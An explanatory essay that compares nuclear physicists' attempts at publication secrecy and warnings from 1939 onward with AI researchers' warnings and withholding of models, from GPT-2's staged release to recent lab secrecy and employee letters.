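# Insider scientists' warnings and voluntary restraint in nuclear physics and AI research

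## The two groups of scientists and what they did

Nuclear physicists between 1939 and the 1950s, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2019, warned governments about a technology they were building and tried to hold back parts of their own work. The physicists worried first about the atomic bomb and then about the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The AI researchers worry about misuse of their systems and about losing control of them. Both groups have withheld results, refused or left work, written to officials and signed statements. Their circumstances differ more than their methods. The physicists began in university laboratories with tiny budgets, and within four years many of them worked for a secret military project. Most of the AI researchers work for companies that sell what they build. Comparing the two groups' behavior and influence does not settle whether AI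 is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

### Fission and the chain reaction

A uranium nucleus can split in two when hit by a neutron, an uncharged particle found in atomic nuclei. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found chemical evidence of this in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the physics and called it fission. Frisch (1939), in *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment*, compared the nucleus to a dividing droplet and gave an estimate of about 200 million electronvolts for the energy released. Burning a fuel releases a few electronvolts per molecule, so one fission releases tens of millions of times as much.

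Splitting one nucleus releases far too little energy for a weapon, which has to split something like a million billion billion of them almost at once. No outside source could supply that many neutrons, so the fissions have to supply their own in a chain reaction. The Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard* recounts that Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, imagined such a reaction in London in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew of an element that could sustain it.

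Suppose each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction p of them split another nucleus. Each fission then causes k = νp further fissions, and after n rounds a single fission has become kⁿ. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, about 80 rounds are enough, in principle, to split a kilogram of uranium. Some neutrons always fail to cause a fission, so p is always less than 1. If ν had turned out to be one or less, k could never have reached 1 with any amount of uranium, and neither a bomb nor a reactor would have been possible. Because ν is about two, a growing chain reaction needs just over half the neutrons to split another nucleus, which is difficult to engineer but physically possible.

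Most of the later work went into raising p. The Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account, lists four things that can happen to a neutron (*CHAPTER II. Statement Of The Problem*, reproduced by Nuclear Weapon Archive). It can escape from the uranium, be absorbed by uranium without splitting it, be absorbed by an impurity, or cause a fission. Escape depends on the lump's surface area and fission on its volume, so a bigger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical size is the size at which neutron gains equal losses. Many impurities had to be reduced to a few parts per million. Fully splitting a kilogram of the right kind of uranium releases about as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT.

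Three teams measured ν, the number of neutrons released per fission, in March 1939, according to Physics History Network's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*: Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, and two at Columbia University in New York, one led by Enrico Fermi and the other consisting of Szilard and Walter Zinn. Szilard and Zinn's equipment was modest. *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (1939) reports that they put 2.3 kilograms of uranium oxide near a gram of radium, used to produce slow neutrons, and counted the fast neutrons that came out. They saw about 50 pulses a minute. When they shielded the uranium from the slow neutrons with a sheet of cadmium, the count fell to 5. From the difference and an estimate of the number of fissions, they calculated that each fission released about two neutrons. They called this a rough estimate and were confident only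 of the order of magnitude.

A value of about two neutrons per fission made a bomb possible in principle but not practical. Niels Bohr had argued in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only the rare form of uranium, U-235, which makes up about one part in 140 of the natural metal. The common form, U-238, mostly absorbs neutrons. A uranium bomb would therefore need nearly pure U-235, and nobody yet knew how to separate it in quantity, so many physicists could reasonably think the danger was remote. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated only in early 1940 that about 5 kilograms of pure U-235 would be enough for a bomb.

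### The physicists and the Manhattan Project

Seven men recur in the nuclear story:

- Leo Szilard fled Germany in 1933, pressed his colleagues for secrecy in 1939, and drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed to President Franklin Roosevelt that August.
- Enrico Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy, led the team that built the first working reactor, in Chicago in December 1942.
- Frédéric Joliot-Curie headed the Paris group, which led the world in chain-reaction experiments until France fell in 1940.
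- Niels Bohr, the Danish theorist, explained the role of U-235 and in 1944 urged Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to consider international control of atomic energy.
- James Franck, a German Nobel laureate in exile, ran the chemistry division at the Chicago laboratory and chaired the committee behind the Franck Report of 1945.
- J. Robert Oppenheimer, an American theorist, directed the laboratory that designed the bombs and became the government's best-known scientific adviser after the war.
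- General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer and no scientist, commanded the whole project from September 1942. He kept Szilard under surveillance for the rest of the war.

Roosevelt responded to Einstein's letter in October 1939 by setting up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which agreed to spend $6,000 on experiments but took until early 1940 to release the money. From June 1940, civilian research bodies headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush oversaw the work. In October 1941 Bush told Roosevelt that British scientists thought a bomb would probably work, and Roosevelt authorised planning for a full-scale effort. The Army took over construction in 1942 through the new Manhattan Engineer District, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. The Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) puts the total cost at $2 billion.

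Most of the work took place at four sites. The Metallurgical Laboratory (Met Lab) at the University of Chicago, under the physicist Arthur Compton, built the reactor and studied plutonium, a second bomb material that reactors make from U-238. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, raising its share of U-235. Hanford in Washington State produced plutonium in bulk, and Los Alamos in New Mexico, under Oppenheimer, designed and assembled the weapons. Groves forbade staff to discuss anything beyond their own task. Szilard openly fought this rule, known as compartmentalization.

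Physics History Network's *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations* records that the Chicago laboratory's staff changed markedly in 1943, after the reactor had worked, as people moved to the other sites. Those who stayed had more time to think about the postwar world than their colleagues racing to finish a bomb at Los Alamos. This is probably part of why the Franck Report and the Szilard petition both came from Chicago.

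### Frontier labs, models and weights

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models of its time. A model is a computer program that developers produce mostly by training it on enormous numbers of examples. Each time the program makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat window, filters and web access to several models.

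By one estimate, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the main stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send in requests, or publish them for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that publication lets other people reuse and modify the model, including in ways its makers never intended.

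AI developers can withhold their models' weights, and the physicists of 1939 had nothing equivalent. Any good laboratory with some uranium and a neutron source could measure the number of neutrons per fission, so keeping it secret could only delay others. Model weights are expensive to produce, and outsiders cannot rebuild them just by knowing that they exist. But withholding them gives only partial protection. Bengio and colleagues describe distillation, in which developers train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers and so gain some of its abilities without seeing its weights. Rival labs can also develop the same abilities on their own.

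### Who counts as an insider

An insider scientist is a researcher who works, or recently worked, on the technology in question and so knows things that outsiders do not. In AI, the clearest examples are current staff. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing automated AI research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that every signatory worked for a company building frontier models, some of them small start-ups. All the signatories are therefore insiders in a loose sense, but some are executives in strategy posts rather than scientists.

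When they leave, former staff know nearly as much as current staff, but their knowledge gradually becomes outdated. Jacob Coxon announced his departure from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years working on the main stage of model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026). He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Outsiders have little means of checking such a charge, so a response from a current employee helps. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended) at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct.

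The academic founders of AI are harder to classify. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio helped invent the methods behind today's models and shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, so for a time he was also recent staff, while Bengio has spent his career mainly at a university. Both understand how the technology works, but neither can see what a lab is currently running internally, and Bengio and colleagues say that outsiders know particularly little about models that companies use only in-house. It seems fair to count the founders as insiders on the science and as well-informed outsiders on the state of any one lab. Einstein held a similar position in the nuclear case. He did not work on fission, and his famous letter reflects an insider's knowledge because Szilard drafted it.

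### Warning, restraint and their neighbours

In an insider warning, an insider scientist tells other people that the technology is dangerous and asks them to act. Voluntary restraint means holding back one's own research, results or products without a legal duty to do so. Unlike a warning, restraint takes effect at once even if nobody else acts, although a competitor may soon undo its effect.

By that test, *Pacing the Frontier* is only a warning. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that it does not ask any company to slow down now, and its signatories went on building models. Anthropic exercised restraint in a 2026 dispute with the US Department of War. The company refused to let the military use its AI in autonomous kill chains (weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision) because it judged the AI too unreliable.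 The department then cancelled Anthropic's contract and eventually made one with OpenAI that permits this use, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*.

A warning can also lead to more of the dangerous work. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible and asked him to secure uranium and support fission research. In the same year, Szilard was asking fellow physicists not to publish. He saw no contradiction, since both requests were meant to keep Germany from getting a bomb first. Some acts are both warning and restraint. By resigning, Coxon withdrew his own labour and gained an occasion to speak.

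Leaking, the unauthorised release of confidential information, is different from warning. Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, which was a leak but not a warning. The Franck Report warned the Secretary of War's advisers without disclosing the secret to outsiders. Whistleblowing is closer to warning. Bengio and colleagues define it as a member of an organisation disclosing illegal or unethical activity inside it. An insider warning does not require wrongdoing, since an insider may well be warning that the danger is growing even though everyone is obeying the rules.

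Outside criticism differs from an insider's warning only in the speaker's position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) observed that a campaign once led by sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres was increasingly led by the labs' own co-founders and chief scientists. Insiders know more, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also have interests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company had helped shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*, and Coxon felt the need to insist that his own warning was not a marketing stunt. Outsiders usually have less commercial interest, and they may be right even without inside knowledge.

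### The two records side by side

| | Nuclear physicists | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding results | 1939–1940: campaign for secrecy on fission | February–November 2019: OpenAI releases its language model GPT-2 in stages |
| Leaving or refusing work | Late 1944: physicist Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos | May 2023: Hinton leaves Google; 2026: Anthropic refuses use in autonomous kill chains; September 2026: Coxon leaves Anthropic |
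| Addressing officials | March 1939: Fermi briefs the US Navy; August 1939: Einstein's letter; 1944: Bohr meets Churchill and Roosevelt; June 1945: Franck Report; July 1945: Szilard petition; October 1949: scientific advisers oppose the hydrogen bomb; April 1954: Oppenheimer defends that advice at his security hearing | July 2023: Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testify to a US Senate subcommittee |
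| Addressing the public | December 1945: first *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*; February 1950: twelve physicists' statement on the hydrogen bomb | March 2023: letter asking for a six-month pause; May 2023: statement on extinction risk; June 2024: "right to warn" letter; October 2025: superintelligence statement; July 2026: *Pacing the Frontier* |

The entries are only a selection, but the two groups in them differ in how publicly they made their appeals. The physicists made their best-known appeals to officials, secretly during the war, and began an organised public campaign only after the bombing of Hiroshima had made the weapon public. AI researchers have mostly appealed to the public and governments at the same time, about products that anyone can try.

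## How physicists tried to keep fission results secret, 1939 to 1940

Publication restraint is an agreement among researchers not to publish a result because of what others might do with it. To outsiders it can look like guarding priority, the much older habit of holding a result back until it is solid and rivals can no longer use a hint of it to reach the next one first. It differs from state classification, in which a government decides what stays secret and punishes disclosure, as the United States did for nuclear research under a 1946 law. The physicists of 1939 were used to guarding priority, but very few had ever thought of withholding a finding because it was dangerous, and many disliked the idea.

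### Szilard's letter and Fermi's objection

Szilard was thinking about secrecy before anyone discovered fission. He patented the neutron chain reaction in 1934, and AI Impacts reports that the British government had agreed by 1936 to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested to Frederick Lindemann, head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that British physicists responded coolly. They thought the proposed reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind, and they suspected he was after money because he took out patents.

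Fission gave Szilard a mechanism that might produce a chain reaction. In January 1939 he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia, to tell Fermi to keep the subject secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard, in *The Intellectual Migration*, recalled that he and Rabi then went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him he put it at 10%. Rabi replied that he would not call a 10% chance of dying remote. Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down something unlikely and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

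On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that a chain reaction in uranium might lead to bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". He said physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject and ask colleagues in England and France to do the same. They had not yet decided, and he would send a cable if they did.

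Szilard described his letter as only a precaution and did not ask Joliot to hold anything back. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy. Weart points out that the French now had every reason to think Fermi would publish first if they waited. Weeks passed without a cable, and Joliot's colleague Lew Kowarski later said the group assumed Szilard's friends had dropped the idea.

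### The neutron measurements of March 1939

Szilard and Zinn detected neutrons from fission on 3 March, using radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. Fermi's team at Columbia then detected them by a different method. In Paris, Joliot, Kowarski and Hans Halban had found them too, and in mid-March they reported in the British journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, but did not yet give the number per fission.

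The Columbia physicists finished their own papers on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the next day. Szilard, Fermi and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, met in Washington a few days later. Szilard and Teller wanted to hold the papers back. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said he would accept the majority's wish and arranged for the journal to delay the papers.

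When they heard about the French note, Fermi concluded that there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended. He also thought that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, since the Americans would see his results without sharing theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, who took his time deciding.

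### The cables to Europe

Meanwhile Szilard's friends tried to build the agreement. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a close friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a proposal. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, so that they would get credit for discovering something first, but the journals would delay printing until they were certain that no harm would follow. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately in the meantime.

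Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett in Manchester, and Eugene Wigner wrote to Paul Dirac in Cambridge, asking him to support Blackett. Wigner warned that American scientists might suffer if they alone withheld their results. Blackett and another leading British physicist, John Cockcroft, quickly promised their support, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate.

Bohr, who was visiting the United States, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and doubted even more that physicists could hide an important result from military experts. He went along with the plan anyway and drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to consult him before publishing, though he apparently did not send it right away. The editor of the *Physical Review* also joined, as did a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that had been looking for neutrons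 from uranium. By early April, the plan needed little more than French consent.

### Joliot's refusal

The French cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press in February about the neutron work of Richard Roberts at the Carnegie Institution. But Roberts had found only delayed neutrons, which fragments of the split nucleus give off some seconds later and which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Science Service had then wrongly reported that the French discovery confirmed his. Szilard cabled back that Roberts's paper was harmless and that his group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied, "Question studied my opinion is to publish now".

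In a letter of 19 April, he wrote that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's reasons and that he agreed with the principle. He said his only reasons for acting as he did were that laboratories outside the agreement were also working on the question, that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained clearly how much energy was at stake, and that an agreement could be effective only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject.

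Weart gives a longer list of reasons, based partly on team members' later memories. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. The team could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics community. They wanted to develop nuclear power and might struggle to raise the money without publishing their discoveries. They also expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Joliot's letter is better evidence than the memories, since he wrote it within two weeks of his decision. But a scientist is unlikely to tell a colleague asking for restraint that he wants to be first, so the memories probably add something true.

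Joliot also did not think that publishing his results would help anyone build a weapon. Physicists then pictured a bomb as tons of natural uranium, and he was right that nobody would build one like that.

Pegram now decided that Columbia should publish as well. According to Szilard, the decision rested partly on a mistake. Rabi had visited Urbana, Illinois, found that the physicist Maurice Goldhaber knew about Columbia's results, and assumed the news was out. But Szilard himself had told Goldhaber, under a pledge of secrecy.

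On 22 April, *Nature* printed the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. Columbia's estimate was about two, and the modern value is about 2.5. For a chain reaction to grow, 29% of the neutrons must split another nucleus if each fission releases 3.5, compared with 40% if it releases 2.5 and just over half if it releases two. The French overestimate therefore made a chain reaction look considerably easier than it was.

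According to Weart, this paper led several scientists to approach their governments. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The paper may also have prompted Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences.

### The arithmetic of a single refusal

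Suppose n groups each know a result, and each independently publishes it with probability p. All of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one publishes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1, this is 41% for 5 groups and 88% for 20. To keep the risk down to 10% with 5 groups, each would need about a 98% chance of staying silent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) uses this formula to show that a group can go wrong even if all its members mean well. In the model, each member estimates the value of an action such as publishing, makes a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Whether anyone acts therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, even if the average estimate is sound. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each member has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action good. In a group of four, the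 chance that somebody acts is about 50%.

The groups of 1939 did not decide independently. Fermi and Pegram leaned towards publishing because Joliot had published, and Joliot refused to withhold his results partly because he thought the Americans had already told the press. If groups tend to decide alike, the chance that at least one publishes is lower than the formula gives for the same p. But the fear of losing a race raises p, and if p rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance that at least one of 5 groups publishes rises from 41% to 83%.

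The groups were also not equally likely to publish. If four groups each have a 5% chance of publishing and a fifth has a 90% chance, the secret gets out 92% of the time, almost entirely because of the fifth. That probably describes April 1939 better than five equal risks do. The model also assumes that everyone cares only about the common good, but the French had money and scientific priority at stake.

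Bostrom and his coauthors recommend a principle of conformity, which they develop further in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Under this principle, people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, for example by accepting the group's decision while still disagreeing with it, as Fermi did in Washington. But it is not obvious which group's decision they should accept. Rabi told Szilard that everyone else at Columbia opposed withholding the papers, so if Szilard had conformed to that group, he would have given up his campaign. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the argument, stresses that Bostrom and his coauthors concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

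### How restraint took hold in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission. In the United States, which was still neutral, publication went on almost as before. In February 1940 Szilard, acting alone, sent the *Physical Review* a paper calculating that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet.

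Szilard was showing restraint, as Weart says, but he was also bargaining. In his draft memoir, *America 1938 through November 1940*, he called sending the paper "drastic action". He planned to publish unless the government asked him not to and started to take the work seriously. Einstein wrote in March that the paper would appear unless somebody held it up, and Roosevelt received a copy of the letter. The threat helped bring about another meeting of the Uranium Committee in late April, where Szilard raised secrecy again. An admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

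Self-censorship hurt young physicists the most, since they had no reputation yet. Szilard had proposed that the government compensate them with extra salary. He nevertheless persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had just measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. Pegram sided with Szilard this time, and Fermi complied.

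At the end of May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that U-238 would turn, in a few steps, into a new element that neutrons could split. The new element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying that there was some official policy, and Turner agreed to delay publication.

The *Physical Review* of 15 June then published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced neptunium, the first step on the route that Turner had just withheld. According to Weart, they had not seen that their work had anything to do with fission, and they had not ignored anyone's request. Scientists protested from as far away as Britain. The episode exposed a weakness in relying on each author's conscience, because an author can hold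 back only what he recognises as dangerous.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed to the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, that a committee review papers before journals printed them. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to about the beginning of June. The resulting Reference Committee covered every field of possible military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. Editors sent him papers they were unsure about. He usually circulated each paper to the other members, among them Pegram, Wigner and the chemist Harold Urey, and then told the editor whether to print it. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note on the authors' public spirit.

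The voluntary scheme worked. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed it six months earlier but that the country was now practically at war. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium, but readers had to wait until after the war for the details, according to a book review in Inference.

Several things had changed since 1939. France was collapsing, so few people still thought the danger remote. Foreign competitors had mostly gone silent, so an American lost less by holding back a paper. And Breit needed a promise only from the editors of American journals, not from every laboratory in the world. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace, 2014), the historian described how individual self-censorship grew into censorship by the scientific community, then into secrecy under civilian officials, and by 1943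 into military secrecy. The people who set up the early stages thought those stages would be temporary.

### Did secrecy cost Germany a reactor?

The strongest claim made for the campaign is based on the carbon measurement. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Ordinary water absorbs too many, so the practical candidates were graphite, which is a form of carbon, and heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen and was very scarce.

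Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as a cross section, its effective size as a target, measured for carbon in millibarns. Anderson and Fermi found 3.0 millibarns in April 1940. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, in Heidelberg, found 7.5, give or take 1. A German colleague, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that carbon would be useless above 7.8. Bothe judged graphite unsuitable, and the German project turned to heavy water but never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Fermi's low value could have led Bothe to blame his sample instead of carbon itself.

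Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) reexamined the German reports in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* and came to doubt most of this story. Bothe had put a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite bricks and measured the diffusion length L, which describes how far neutrons spread before a nucleus absorbs them. The absorption cross section is then 1/(3N²σL²), where N is the number of atoms per unit volume and σ is the cross section for scattering, meaning collisions that deflect a neutron without absorbing it. Bothe took σ to be 4 barns, while the modern figure is 4.93, so his result was too high. The correction lowers the absorption cross section of his graphite from 9.2 to 7.7 millibarns.

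That is still a bad result compared with the American graphites, which come out between 4.1 and 5.5 millibarns with the same correction, and pure carbon, at about 3.2. The German graphite really was too impure, mainly because of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly even at a few parts per million. Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading theorist, later blamed air between Bothe's bricks, but Park and colleagues calculated that even 1% of air would have more than doubled the reading.

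Bothe was wrong to blame the carbon. He burned some graphite, measured how much the ash absorbed, and attributed the rest of the absorption to carbon, not knowing that boron escapes during burning. Fermi ran the same test within two weeks of him and found the same puzzling shortfall. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron by April 1941, and the army's reviewers knew about it when they assessed the project in February 1942. They rejected graphite anyway because they thought it was practically impossible to purify further. Good graphite requires good coke, which Germany lacked and also needed for steel. In the winter of 1941–42, however, American researchers learned of an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania.

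Fermi's secret measurement was not reliable either. The graphite he probably used had an absorption cross-section of about 5.2 millibarns, so his figure of 3.0 was too low and only by chance close to the value for pure carbon. A repeat of the experiment in 1942 gave 4.9. Heisenberg had already predicted 3 millibarns in 1939, so if Columbia had published Fermi's result, German physicists would have seen support for a figure they already had.

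Publishing a low American value in 1940 might still have mattered a little, because it could have led the Germans to look for purer carbon before their army lost patience. After the war a Siemens manager told Heisenberg that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite in 1940, although he may have been thinking of a heat treatment that does not remove boron. Weart adds that British and Soviet physicists also neglected carbon for a time, which Park and colleagues do not dispute. But boron and a shortage of coke are enough to explain why Germany built no graphite reactor, and secrecy probably contributed little.

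### What the silence gave away

Withholding papers left a gap in the journals that attentive readers could notice. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign journals in 1942 and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union resume its own research, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts.

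His letter was probably not decisive. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, attribute the Kremlin's growing interest to Soviet intelligence, which had reported on the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. Spies could supply details that no one could infer from the absence of published papers. Szilard had drawn a similar inference about Germany. In a letter to Joliot of 7 April 1940, he mentioned reports that Germany was preventing publications on uranium and working on it in secret, and he asked whether Joliot would now reconsider.

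### Two verdicts on the campaign

Weart thinks the 1939 attempt nearly succeeded and then failed disastrously. He judges the 1940 effort much more favorably, when physicists achieved nearly complete censorship without government involvement. In his view, self-censorship is difficult but possible when the danger is great enough, and late secrecy may be far better than none.

Katja Grace wrote a case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her findings. She agrees that Szilard caused physicists to withhold many sensitive results, and she thinks he probably slowed the German project, on average over the ways things could have gone. But she doubts that this made much difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. She also concludes that Joliot's paper caused several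 powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That seems too strong, since Weart describes official research into nuclear energy rather than weapons programmes, and Wellerstein dates the American bomb-building programme only to late 1942.

Grace's verdict on Germany holds up better than Weart's. Weart's case for a large effect depends heavily on graphite, and the German reports have weakened that case. Complete success in 1939 would probably have made little difference. Under Weisskopf's plan, British laboratories would have received the manuscripts, so secrecy would mainly have delayed Germany and the Soviet Union. The delay would have lasted only until some laboratory outside the agreement counted the neutrons itself.

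## Withholding AI models and results

AI developers who hold back a model usually use either staged release or restricted access. In a staged release, the developer publishes the model in steps, usually starting with smaller or weaker versions, and watches for misuse between steps. Everything is normally public by the end. Under restricted access, only approved users can work with the model, and the restriction can last indefinitely.

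Withholding a model or result to prevent misuse can look from outside just like commercial secrecy, where a company hides its work from competitors to make more money. Companies often have both motives, and outsiders can't observe either. But a company worried mainly about misuse has much more reason than one guarding a trade secret to explain what it is withholding and what would change its mind, and to share the model with people who can reduce the danger, even at rival firms.

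### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on about eight million web pages. A language model continues a passage of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI published a paper on the method but released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam. OpenAI also withheld the code and training data, which Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) called an unusual step.

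The releases came in four steps. The last column shows the credibility scores, out of 10, that respondents to a Cornell University survey gave each version's writing.

| Parameters | Release | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February 2019 | – |
| 355 million | May 2019 | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 20 August 2019 | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 5 November 2019 | 6.91 |

OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI combined this staged release with restricted access, letting four research organisations examine the full model before its release.

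By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. None had published a full-size model, and some were deliberately following OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would release his own copy, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Two days after OpenAI's August post, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, ended this restraint by putting a 1.5-billion-parameter copy online. They had built it with about $50,000 of cloud computing, and they argued that withholding a model offers little protection if two graduates can rebuild it.

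When OpenAI released its own full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no case of it. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that misuse was possible by further training GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

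OpenAI also released a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but warned that this was not accurate enough to rely on alone. Suppose, for example, that 1 article in 100 is machine-written and that a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. Out of 10,000 articles, it catches 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flags 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five in six flagged articles are false alarms.

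The lack of misuse does not show that staged release prevented it. By November a full-size copy had been online for more than two months, and the 774-million-parameter version's text was almost as credible as the largest version's. GPT-2 probably wasn't very dangerous, although OpenAI admitted that it could not see every threat.

Many AI researchers had said as much in February. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its model, spreading fear and making its results harder to reproduce. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, was milder. His institute had released its own language model in stages, and he told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as practice. He expected the field to need examples of how to handle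 high-stakes research, and OpenAI was making one because none existed. Clark's defence holds even if GPT-2 was harmless, but people may take the next warning less seriously after a false alarm.

### Labs stop publishing their methods

Gokaslan and Cohen could rebuild GPT-2 because OpenAI had described how it worked. For GPT-3, OpenAI again published a detailed paper in 2020, but it withheld the weights and sold access through its own servers. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also left the model's size, training data, hardware and training method out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time and that he expected safety to matter more later.

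Google became more secretive in the same period. According to the Washington Post, its AI chief Jeff Dean told staff in February 2023 to publish papers only after the company turned the work into products. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important. Both newspapers described the changes as attempts to protect Google's competitive position.

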